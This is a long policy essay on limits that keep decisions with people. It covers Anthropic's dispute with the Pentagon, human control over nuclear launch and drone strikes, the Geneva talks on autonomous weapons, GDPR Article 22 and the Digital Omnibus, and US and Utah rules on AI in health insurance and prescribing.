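The Pentagon agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, about 0.7% of the $14 billion in annualized revenue that Anthropic reported in February 2026. But Anthropic told the California court that the full set of punitive measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least 20 times the agreement's yearly value. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about the consequences of working with it. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a rival model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

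Lin's preliminary order of 26 March suspended most of the measures, so nobody knows what their full cost would have been. Anthropic says the designation has already cost it billions of dollars in business, but the company has an incentive to give a high figure.

Anthropic also gained customers. On 28 February, the day after Trump's post, Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store, and Anthropic said that new sign-ups were breaking daily records. Some new users probably came because of the company's Super Bowl advertising three weeks earlier. Most new users pay nothing, but about 420,000 extra subscribers at $20 a month would bring in as much as the lost agreement.

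By early April Anthropic's annual revenue rate had passed $30 billion, more than double the February figure. Most of its revenue comes from businesses, many of which use Claude to write software, so the refusal probably caused little of this growth. But the growth does show that Anthropic could keep the limit and still expand quickly. Keeping it hurt the business much less than keeping the promise to pause might have.

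A buyer can easily replace a supplier only if a rival's product is about as good, and parts of the US government still wanted Anthropic's best model after the government had blacklisted the company. According to news reports in the court record, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, began using Mythos in April. In June, *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) described agencies clamouring for new AI tools while the White House gave no guidance. *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) reported that the administration was still divided over the company in September.

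### Substitution when the customer is a state

Anthropic kept both its limit and its place in the wider market, but the Pentagon obtained the service elsewhere. Anthropic's success is more reassuring for an engineer who doesn't want to work on autonomous weapons than for an American worried about surveillance, whose protection now depends on the law and on the terms other suppliers accepted.

The Pentagon could turn to Anthropic's rivals, but the pressure on Anthropic came from the Pentagon itself. Hegseth pointed to other suppliers when he made his demand. Without them, he would have had to accept the bans, do without a frontier model or try to compel Anthropic. An ordinary customer who dislikes a supplier's terms can only take its own business elsewhere. The Pentagon also tried to drive away Anthropic's other customers, so Anthropic stood to lose far more by keeping its bans than it would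 have from competition alone.

Anthropic's refusal may have improved the terms of the agreements that replaced its own. OpenAI was under close public scrutiny when it announced safeguards on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and it tightened the surveillance safeguard within days. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, also filed a brief supporting Anthropic. But the designation gives their employers a reason not to go further, as Henderson warned.

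The Pentagon has four capable suppliers and needs only one to agree to a particular use. If each independently had an 80% chance of refusing, there would be only about a 41% chance that all four would refuse. Even a limit that most suppliers support is therefore more likely than not to fail, unless they can agree on it together or a law imposes it on the buyer.

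## States: human decisions over nuclear launch and drone strikes

Unlike the Pentagon, which could replace Anthropic, a state cannot replace a rival that ignores a limit. A state that lets only people decide to use force must therefore accept the disadvantage or reach an agreement with its enemies. As far as outsiders can tell, every nuclear state has kept humans in charge of launch decisions through decades of arms racing. In the war between Ukraine and Russia, human control over drone strikes began to loosen within about two years.

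### Why a nuclear state can afford to wait

Nuclear deterrence works by convincing an enemy that an attack would bring unbearable retaliation. It fails if the enemy could destroy all of a state's weapons first, so the larger nuclear states maintain second-strike forces, weapons that would survive an attack and could hit back. Most of these states hide missiles on submarines, and Russia and China also move some on trucks.

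A missile takes about half an hour to fly between continents, and less if a submarine fires it from nearby. A president who receives a warning may have only minutes before the warheads land. But if the country has its own missile submarines at sea, they will survive the attack, so the president can wait for confirmation and retaliate later. Such a country doesn't need the minutes it would save by letting software launch without the president.

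Suppose a warning has a probability *p* of being real. If the state waits and the attack is real, it loses some of its ability to retaliate, a loss of *L*. If it launches and the warning is false, it starts a nuclear war by mistake, a loss of *W*. Launching at once is better only if *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*W*, which means

*p* > *W* / (*W* + *L*)

Let *W* be 1,000. For a state with most of its missiles at sea, *L* might be 1, and it should launch at once only if it is more than 99.9% sure the warning is real. If all its missiles were in silos that the enemy could hit, *L* might be 500, and the threshold would fall to 67%. These numbers are illustrative, but they show why a state with safe submarines loses little by waiting.

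### The false alarm of 1983

On 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a Soviet warning centre near Moscow when a new satellite system reported one American missile and then four more. Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm, reasoning that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles. He also distrusted the new system, and ground radar showed nothing. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for missile exhaust.

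Petrov did not control any missiles, and his superiors might have doubted the warning too, so he may not have prevented a war by himself. But he checked the alarm against what he knew about how wars begin, which the satellites' data did not include. Programmers could write the same check into software today, but only because they know about this mistake. In 1979 a training exercise appeared on American warning screens as a real attack, and in 1980 a faulty computer chip produced more false alarms. Each time, officers checked other sensors and found no missiles.

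### Perimeter

The Soviet Union came closer than any other state is known to have come to automating retaliation. Its Perimeter system, which Western writers often call "Dead Hand", entered service in the mid-1980s to make sure that the country could hit back even if an attack killed its leaders. Most of what outsiders know comes from former Soviet officers and officials who spoke to the American analyst Bruce Blair, who made the system public in 1993, and to the journalist David Hoffman, who wrote *The Dead Hand* (2009). In their accounts, it worked roughly as follows:

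1. The leadership activated the system during a crisis.
2. Sensors looked for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
3. The system checked whether it still had contact with the military command.
4. If there had been explosions and contact was lost, authority to launch passed to a few officers in a deep bunker.
5. If those officers went ahead, special rockets took off and broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles.

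According to Hoffman, the Soviet Union considered a version without the officers but rejected it. It is less clear how much choice the officers had. A crew trained to follow a checklist might have treated the loss of contact with an apparently destroyed country as an order to launch.

Perimeter may also have made it easier for Soviet leaders to wait. A leader who trusts that retaliation will follow even if he is killed has less reason to fire on a doubtful warning. Automating part of the retaliation could therefore protect human judgment about whether to act on a warning. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces said that Perimeter still existed and was on duty. Nobody outside Russia can verify whether officers still make the final choice.

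### Promises that nobody can check

In 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised to keep human control over all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia joined neither statement. In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command systems, and the United States and Russia were among the few states to vote against it. Nuclear states often resist rules that others write for their arsenals, so these votes don't show that either country plans to automate launch.

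In October 2024 the Biden administration prohibited US agencies from using AI to remove the human "in the loop" from actions critical to a president's nuclear decisions. No agency could obtain a waiver, according to the Arms Control Association's *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security*. The ban was in a framework issued under a memorandum, NSM-25. In June 2026 President Trump rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance" in *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, so the ban has probably lapsed.

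Congress had meanwhile written a similar policy into the defence law for fiscal year 2025, which a president can't rescind by memorandum. The advocacy group Encode's *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* explains that the policy allows AI in early warning and communications but leaves the final authorization to people. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft law that would go further, prohibiting the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It would still allow AI to help choose nuclear targets, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

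Rivalry probably did not cause the apparent loss of the 2024 ban. NSPM-11 replaced a previous president's whole policy on AI and national security, and it contains no argument for automated launch.

Arms inspectors can count missiles and submarines, but they can't tell by looking at a missile whether a person or a program would order its launch. Even if a state let them inspect its command system, it could change the software after they left. A promise that a person will give the final order also doesn't cover the information that person relies on. If software had filtered the satellite data in 1983 and shown Petrov only a confident conclusion, he would have had less reason to doubt it. Global Issues' *AI on track to ‘crowd out’ human decision-making in warfare* (2026) reports that Robin Geiss, the head of the UN's disarmament research institute, warned at a press briefing that AI is gaining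 responsibilities at the expense of human judgment, including in the nuclear domain. He did not claim that any state had automated launch.

Waiting would become riskier if enemies learned to track submarines, or built missile defences good enough to stop a weakened retaliation. Faster missiles and attacks on communications would have a similar effect. States with few weapons and vulnerable leaders already face this problem. North Korea, one such state, passed a law in 2022 that orders an automatic and immediate nuclear strike if an attack endangers its command system. "Automatic" may refer to standing orders for officers rather than a machine, but the law rules out waiting in either case.

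### How jamming rewards autonomy

The pilot of a small attack drone usually steers it by radio while watching video from its camera. A jammer drowns out these signals with radio noise. Defenders put jammers near what they want to protect, so the pilot is most likely to lose the link in the last seconds before a strike, when control matters most.

A drone with onboard target recognition can continue after losing the link to its pilot. In the simplest version, the pilot chooses a vehicle on the screen and software keeps the drone pointed at it, so a person still decides what to attack. But if jamming spreads further from the target, the drone may lose contact before the pilot has found anything, which gives the army a reason to let software do the searching too. Together, these solutions to practical problems can remove the person from the decision to attack.

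Drones can resist jamming without being autonomous. Ukraine and Russia both use drones that trail a thin optical fibre, which carries the pilot's commands in place of radio. This keeps the decision with a person, but the fibre adds some weight and somewhat reduces range and manoeuvrability. A military that reserves the decision for a person therefore gives up the advantage an autonomous drone has over the best piloted alternative, which is smaller than the advantage it has over a jammed drone.

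Russia and Ukraine both reportedly field drones that can steer themselves towards a target after a pilot has selected it. Claims that drones choose their own targets are harder to assess because the sources have an interest in making them. In 2023 the Ukrainian company Saker, which had a commercial interest, said that its drones had carried out attacks of this kind on a small scale. In 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence, which had reason to alarm the country's allies about Russian technology, said that a Russian drone, the V2U, could find and select targets by itself. Ukrainian officials have generally said that a person makes the final decision in their own forces.

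The best-known figures on effectiveness come from Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, who wrote in 2025 that autonomous guidance raised the success rate of drone strikes from 10–20% to around 70–80%. At illustrative prices, a $500 piloted drone that hits 15% of the time costs about $3,300 per hit. Adding $100 of software that raises the rate to 75% lowers this to $800.

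Such success rates are easy to inflate. Much of the information about drones in this war comes from the companies that make them and the forces that use them, which have little reason to publicize failures. A developer may count only the drones that got close enough for the software to take over. If half of all drones launched were lost before that point, a 75% success rate would mean that only 37.5% of launches ended in a hit, and each hit would cost $1,600. The software would still halve the cost of a hit, so an army could reasonably want it even if it distrusted the advertised figure.

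### Could autonomous strikes be more accurate?

NSPM-11 makes a humanitarian case for military AI, saying it can "enable precise operations that minimize harm to civilians". A drone that loses its link to its operator may crash into a house. Software doesn't panic or want revenge, and the roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that machines might eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. If Arkin is right, requiring a person to make every decision could lead to more civilian deaths.

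The argument is stronger for hitting a chosen target than for choosing it. Software that recognizes a tank can follow it through smoke better than a pilot with a broken video link. Recognizing that a soldier is trying to surrender, or that a man with a shovel is a farmer, requires much more understanding of the situation. Better accuracy might also encourage more attacks. If software halves the number of civilians killed per strike but makes strikes so cheap that an army carries out three times as many, civilian deaths rise by 50%.

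Independent tests could show how far the argument is true of a particular weapon. According to the Arms Control Association, the Senate committee's draft would assign those tests to the Pentagon's own testing office, whose budget the Pentagon has proposed to cut by two thirds.

### What US Directive 3000.09 requires

The US rules on autonomous weapons are looser than officials sometimes suggest. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09 and first issued in 2012, defines a weapon as autonomous if it can select and attack targets by itself once activated. It requires designers to make sure that commanders and operators of such weapons can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force.

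The directive does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each strike. It also does not ban any type of weapon, as the Pentagon official Michael Horowitz told reporters, including Breaking Defense, when the 2023 version came out. Its main safeguard is a review in which three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before the forces receive it. They check, among other things, that the weapon can keep to the time and area its commander intended, and that it has passed realistic tests and a legal review.

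Many weapons do not need this review:

- Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. A drone that follows a vehicle chosen by its pilot belongs here.
- Supervised systems that defend bases, ships, vehicles or drones against objects such as incoming missiles. In a mass attack, a person approving each shot would be as far behind as a human market maker in a race for stale quotes.
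- Weapons that use certain non-lethal methods against equipment.

The deputy defence secretary can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticized the directive for keeping such waivers and for leaving important terms ambiguous.

A defence official told NOTUS, in *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop". That may be true in practice, but the directive doesn't require it. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through the senior review. Either nobody had proposed a weapon that needed one, or the Pentagon had waived the requirement. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) says the department has shared little about how it applies the directive. Outsiders therefore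 can't tell whether the rule has ever stopped or delayed a weapon.

In NSPM-11, Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive previously had no fixed revision cycle. A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Pete Hegseth to ask how the Pentagon would protect soldiers and allies if a rapid revision shortened testing or reduced human judgment (Gallego 2026). The deadline passed on 3 September, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version.

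In his memorandum, Trump justifies faster adoption partly by competition, saying that rivals use military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". But he also blames American bureaucracy, and he doesn't name a weapon that the directive held back or a battle in which a rival gained from having no such rule. The memorandum is therefore weak evidence that rivals forced the change, though a government may reasonably act before it loses a battle.

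The Senate committee's draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous technology, but would also write the human judgment standard into law and require means of stopping a weapon and records of how it selected targets. The Pentagon is also planning an Autonomous Warfare Command to unite its scattered drone programmes. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports a target of 1 October 2027 for its first operations, though a new command of this kind needs Congress's approval.

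Keeping a person in the process may not preserve much control. Witnesses told Congress in September that human approval might not be enough as AI shortens the time available to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

### The UN talks in Geneva

States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. They have not agreed on a definition of autonomous weapons (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The convention works by consensus, so any one of its 128 parties can block a decision.

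At the November 2026 review conference, a majority wanted to negotiate a binding agreement. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the effort, and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing law already covered these weapons.

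Løvold favours a treaty, but *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives a detailed account of how the text was weakened. Early in the week, most states backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By early on Saturday 21 November, they were offering to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions", which might not be binding. Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to the mention of prohibitions and restrictions. Within about two hours both had been removed, and states agreed only to "elaborate" an instrument.

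Experts will work on that text in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide later whether it should bind them. The Swiss government, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called this a significant step forward. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules.

Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, blames Russia for the block, while JURIST and Løvold also blame the United States. Løvold writes that both countries spent days weakening the text before Russia made the final refusals. The United States had already hardened its position, voting for a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons in 2024 and against one in 2025.

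Supporters could now negotiate a treaty elsewhere, without the states that object. Governments banned anti-personnel landmines this way in 1997, and most countries joined, but the United States, Russia and China did not. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland decided to leave the landmine treaty because of the threat from Russia. If Russia stayed out of a treaty on autonomous weapons, any neighbours that joined would likewise be bound by a limit that their most likely enemy had never accepted.

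### Why the two limits differ

| | Nuclear launch | Drone strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **Cost of waiting for a person** | Low while submarines and mobile missiles can survive an attack | High when jamming cuts the link |
| **When a rival's gain would show** | Only in a nuclear war | Within days or weeks |
| **Whether outsiders can check** | Hardly at all | Hardly at all |

Outsiders can't verify either limit, so verification does not explain why the limit on nuclear launch has lasted better than the one on drone strikes. Verification matters less for nuclear launch because a state with submarines that are safe from attack does best by keeping a person in charge, whatever its rivals do. If Russia secretly automated its missiles, the United States would be in more danger, but automating American missiles too would only add a second source of accidents. Signatories to the joint promises therefore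 give up little, and the survival of those promises is weak evidence of how states would treat a limit that required them to give up more.

Drones create the opposite incentive. Ukraine needs software that resists jamming because Russia jams its drones, so it gains from that software even if Russia has none. The same is true for Russia. Even if both would prefer a war without machines that choose their targets, each does better by building them, as in the prisoner's dilemma. An agreement would therefore need inspection and penalties, but inspection is very difficult. A drone may need only a software update to go from following a pilot's choice of target to making its own, and the wreckage may not show who chose the target.

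Armies also learn about drones much faster than about nuclear weapons. A unit can compare this month's strikes with last month's, and its enemy can study captured drones and copy what works. No state can test automated nuclear retaliation against an enemy in this way. That slows any race to adopt it, but it also means a government that wrongly trusted automation would get no warning before a catastrophe.

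Better drones could eventually make it riskier for a nuclear state to wait for a person to decide on a launch. In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled small drones deep into Russia and damaged or destroyed several long-range bombers, including types that can carry nuclear weapons. Ukraine's security service said AI helped guide drones that lost their signal. The attack did not hit Russia's submarines, so Russia could still retaliate after a nuclear strike. If cheap autonomous machines could also find submarines or mobile launchers, a state that waited might lose its ability to retaliate.

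## Laws that reserve decisions for people in credit, hiring and health insurance

Unlike nuclear states, lenders have a government above them. If a law requires every lender to have a person read each refusal, a careful lender no longer loses borrowers to a faster rival. Suppose a review costs $15 and lenders refuse two applicants for each one they accept. The reviews then add $30 to the cost of each loan, and lenders can pass most of it on to borrowers because no rival can undercut them by skipping the review. The limit is as expensive as before, but its cost relative to rivals, *c* in the growth model, drops to about zero.

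Requiring people to make these decisions still costs money. Loans become slightly more expensive, a few small ones are no longer worth making, and small lenders may pay more per application than large ones. The law also covers only one jurisdiction. If lenders can move to a place with looser rules, or lend from there, the government that passed the law has to compete with other governments.

### Whether governments race

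US credit cards show how such a race can happen. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled, in *Marquette National Bank v. First of Omaha*, that a national bank could charge customers in other states whatever interest its home state allowed. South Dakota lifted its cap on interest rates, and Citibank moved its card business there from New York. Delaware passed a similar law in 1981 to attract banks. New York's cap did not protect a New Yorker with a South Dakota card. The race depended on the bank's home state, not the customer's, setting the limit on interest.

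Research on other areas of law gives mixed results. Companies can choose which US state's corporate law governs them, and Robert Daines (2001) found that those incorporated in Delaware were worth more than similar companies elsewhere, which suggests that investors like its law. But Lucian Bebchuk and Alma Cohen (2003) found that states that shielded managers from takeovers kept more of their local companies, which suggests that managers choose for their own benefit. On pollution, Michael Greenstone (2002) estimated that US counties forced to tighten their air rules lost about 590,000 jobs in polluting industries over 15 years, relative to other counties, so industry does respond to strict rules. Yet David Konisky (2007) found that states follow their competitors in tightening environmental enforcement as well as in loosening it.

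Tax provides clearer evidence of a race between countries. Michael Devereux, Ben Lockwood and Michela Redoano (2008) found that rich countries cut corporate tax in response to each other's cuts, and the average rate fell from nearly 50% in the early 1980s to under 35% by 2001. Ronald Davies and Krishna Vadlamannati (2013) found that countries also lower labour standards in response to each other, more by weakening enforcement than by changing the law. Countries could likewise weaken enforcement of a right to a human decision without changing the law.

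The political scientist David Vogel described the opposite pattern, which he called the California effect, in *Trading Up* (1995). Congress let California keep stricter car exhaust standards than the rest of the country. Carmakers met them because they would not give up California's buyers, and other states later adopted the same standards. A company that already meets a strict rule in one market has less reason to oppose it in others, and may even support it there because it would burden competitors.

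Legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" in 2012 for the European Union's similar influence on the world. The effect works best when a market is too large to abandon, its government is able and willing to regulate strictly, and the rule protects customers who will not move away. Companies must also find it cheaper to follow one standard everywhere than to maintain two.

Human review does not meet the last condition well. A carmaker saves money by building one engine for every market, but a lender can have a person review refusals in Germany and let software refuse applicants in Texas. When the EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), took effect in 2018, Microsoft extended the law's main rights to customers worldwide. Facebook instead switched about 1.5 billion non-European users from its Irish terms to its American ones, which kept the law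 from covering them.

Governments can copy a rule even when companies don't. Brazil's 2018 data law, modelled partly on the GDPR, let people ask for a person to review an automated decision. In 2019 President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed the requirement that the reviewer be a person. He argued in his veto message that the requirement would make many start-ups' business plans unworkable and reduce the supply of credit. This was an argument about competition, but he was forecasting these effects, not reporting that companies had left.

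### What Article 22 gives a refused borrower

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them similarly seriously. The law's preamble gives two examples, the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention. The right has three exceptions:

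1. The decision is necessary for a contract with the person.
2. A law authorizes it and protects the person's interests.
3. The person has explicitly consented.

When a company relies on the exceptions for contracts or explicit consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 22 of the GDPR therefore reserves decisions for people, but with large exceptions. Much depends on when an automated decision counts as "necessary" for a contract. European regulators have read the word narrowly, so a lender that could practically use underwriters has trouble showing that it needs software to decide alone.

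Companies found another gap by dividing the work. SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau, scores how likely people are to repay, and banks use the scores to decide whether to lend. When a refused applicant asked SCHUFA about the score, SCHUFA could answer that the bank had made the decision, and the bank could answer that one of its staff had. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice closed this gap by ruling that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. SCHUFA therefore needs one of the three exceptions too.

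The court did not define how much reliance on a score is too much. If a bank's staff refuse 98 of every 100 people whose scores fall below some level, their decisions plainly rest mostly on the score. A bank that gives its staff real discretion runs less legal risk, but it must pay for the time they spend using it.

Fines have been modest. In 2023 Berlin's data protection authority fined a bank €300,000 because it would not explain why its software had refused a credit card to a customer with a good credit record and a high regular income.

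### Britain and the Digital Omnibus

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but narrowed this part of it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Companies may now let software make most decisions that significantly affect people, provided they tell those people and offer human intervention on request. The stricter rule still applies to decisions based on sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if no person was meaningfully involved, which could include decisions where staff merely sign what the software recommends.

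The EU limits how far British data protection law can diverge from its own. Personal data flows freely from the EU to Britain only while the European Commission, the EU's executive, considers British protection essentially equivalent to the EU's. The Commission renewed that finding in December 2025, after Britain had passed the Act, so evidently the EU will accept a narrower Article 22.

The Commission had by then proposed to loosen the original through its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws published in November 2025. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the package would turn Article 22 from a right not to be subject to automated decisions into a list of cases in which they are allowed. According to *EU Commission unveils Digital Omnibus*, by the law firm Arendt, it would also let a company automate a decision that a contract requires, even if the company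 could have decided in some other way.

The EU's member states, negotiating through the Council of the EU, rejected the first change and kept the substance of the second. The Council's April note, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), restores "the structure of the prohibition with limited exemptions". It adds that a decision made by software can be necessary for a contract even if a person could make that decision instead.

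| Version | Starting point | Can a lender automate refusals that a person could make? |
|---|---|---|
| **EU law now** | Prohibition with exceptions | Doubtful without consent or a special law |
| **Britain's 2025 Act** | Permission, except for sensitive data | Yes |
| **Commission's proposal** | Permission with conditions | Yes, for a contract |
| **Council's 2026 drafts** | Prohibition with exceptions | Yes, for a contract |

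The privacy campaign group European Digital Rights (EDRi, 2026) had objected to both changes, arguing that the first would weaken Article 22 as "a structural safeguard" and that the second would greatly expand companies' discretion. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed the Council's decision to drop the first change. But courts read exceptions to a prohibition narrowly only where the text leaves them room, and the Council's wording on contracts leaves little. A lender would gain nearly as much from the Council's version as from the Commission's.

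Under all four versions, most people refused by software can still ask for a person to review the decision. Reviewing refusals only on request costs far less than reviewing all of them. At $15 a review, a lender that refuses 10,000 applicants spends $150,000 if a person must read every refusal, but $4,500 if 3% of those applicants ask for a review.

A right that depends on a request mostly protects people who know about it and have the energy to use it. American health insurance gives some idea of how few people make such requests. Private insurers that run Medicare Advantage, a form of public cover for older people, refused about 3.2 million requests for advance approval of care in 2023, according to the health research organization KFF. Patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of the refusals, and more than 80% of those appeals succeeded at least partly. People probably appeal the clearest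 mistakes, so the other refusals were probably wrong less often. But if even a fifth of them were wrong, more than half a million mistakes went uncorrected.

### Whether competition explains the Omnibus

Supporters of the Omnibus defend it as a way to make Europe more competitive. Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR* reports that the Commission justified wider use of personal data by "the urgency of restoring Europe's competitiveness". European Newsroom describes pressure from member states and technology companies, and reports that German chancellor Friedrich Merz and French president Emmanuel Macron called for looser digital rules the day before the proposal appeared. When the Council settled its position on 21 October 2026, Irish minister Thomas Byrne said the measures would "reduce compliance costs and boost competitiveness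 and innovation", according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*.

This argument is fairly weak for Article 22. Unlike the interest caps in the credit card case, the GDPR applies according to where the customer is. A Texan company that lends to people in Germany has to obey it, so German lenders don't lose those borrowers to looser American law. Companies based in the EU also have to apply the GDPR to their foreign customers, which puts them at some disadvantage abroad, but retail lending, hiring and health insurance are mostly local. The likelier gain from relaxing Article 22 is lower costs at home, which a government might want even without foreign competition.

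The Commission also lacks good evidence on the size of the gain. The Jacques Delors Centre, a Berlin research institute, objects that no comprehensive impact assessment supports the package and that its savings estimates are one-sided. It adds that where foreign technology companies dominate a market, "looser rules risk entrenching foreign big tech". At a hearing described in IAPP's *European Parliament LIBE hearing tackles Digital Omnibus skepticism*, members of the European Parliament asked about the influence of American lobbying.

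Berjon argues in *A Real Digital Omnibus for European Competitiveness and Security* that good regulation is a precondition of competitiveness, because businesses invest where rules are clear and protections dependable. The Council of the EU's June draft, *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), also describes EU digital law as a possible source of competitive advantage, though it proposes to lighten that law.

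Business groups complain that governments have done too little. *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler*, from the Swedish employers' federation Svenskt Näringsliv, calls the Council's changes a step in completely the wrong direction. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) objects that the Council is giving more power to the regulators whose strict readings made reform necessary. Governments would probably not have disappointed companies this much if they were simply competing to attract them.

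None of these changes to Article 22 is law yet. In *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, Rudl (2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, and that Parliament is expected to settle its own in February. A June draft by two parliamentary committees largely preserved the existing safeguards on automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026).

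The EU has enacted another part of the package, which delays some duties under its AI Act. The Act classes software for credit scoring, recruitment and health insurance pricing as high-risk and requires human oversight of it. The vote in Parliament was 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026), and the Council gave its final approval on 29 June (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). Parliament's draft had moved the start date for these uses to 2 December 2027 (European Outdoor Group, *Publication of the IMCO-LIBE draft report and amendments on the AI Omnibus*). That draft gave companies 16 months beyond the original date of August 2026.

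### Who may refuse medical care in the United States

In 2023 the news organization ProPublica reported that doctors at the health insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software had selected the claims and the doctors signed the refusals in batches, so a person had technically made every decision. Cigna said the system sped up payment for routine tests.

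California responded to such reports with SB 1120, which took effect in January 2025. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, may deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical need. Software may still approve care by itself. Any software the insurer uses must consider the patient's own history and circumstances, not only group data. California had required a clinician for refusals based on medical need since about 2000, so SB 1120 mostly clarified that the rule still applied when insurers used AI, and it probably added little to their costs.

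Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas passed similar laws in 2025. Nebraska's bars insurers from basing a refusal solely on AI, and Arizona's requires a medical director to review each refusal personally and exercise independent judgment. These states may have copied California or heard the same complaints from doctors and patients. They raised their standards within months of each other and showed little fear of losing insurers, who can't move their customers to another state.

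Employers can avoid state rules more easily. A federal law, ERISA, largely prevents states from regulating health plans that employers fund themselves, and more than 60% of Americans with insurance through work are in such plans. If state rules raised premiums noticeably, more employers could switch to funding their own plans.

The federal government has also tried to override state AI laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing many of them, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court and threatened to withhold broadband funding from states whose laws his administration considered onerous. The order describes a race with adversaries in which American AI companies must be "free to innovate without cumbersome regulation". In March 2026 the White House asked Congress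 for a national framework that would override many state laws.

A single national standard has advantages. Under separate state rules, a small company that sells hiring software in 50 states could spend more on lawyers than on testing. If Congress adopted SB 1120's rule nationally, it would also cover self-funded plans. But the 2025 proposal would have removed state rules without replacing them with an equivalent national one.

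Rivalry with China is also a poor reason to override this limit. Californian insurers don't compete with Chinese ones, and taking longer to refuse a knee operation has no obvious effect on who builds the best AI models. A state might also protect its rule from an override aimed at AI laws by leaving AI out of the text, as California did in its original law.

### Utah's prescribing pilot

Utah has loosened a limit that other states keep. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy runs a regulatory sandbox, which lets it suspend some state rules for companies testing AI. In January 2026 it allowed the company Doctronic to use AI to renew prescriptions for chronic conditions without a doctor. Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) describes this as the first state-approved programme of its kind.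 Quarles' *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals* noted at the time that it covered only renewals. In October the state extended the approach to first prescriptions.

The new pilot belongs to Nolla Health, whose app treats adults with acne that is not severe. The software works from photographs of the face and structured medical data. It can only choose among treatments approved in advance, all of them applied to the skin. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), physician review loosens in three stages:

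1. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before the patient receives it.
2. In a stage covering 500 patients, the software prescribes by itself and a physician checks its decisions afterwards, every day.
3. After that, a physician checks a sample every week.

Under Doctronic's terms, physicians similarly verify the first 250 prescription renewals in each class of drug and then about 10% at random, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*.

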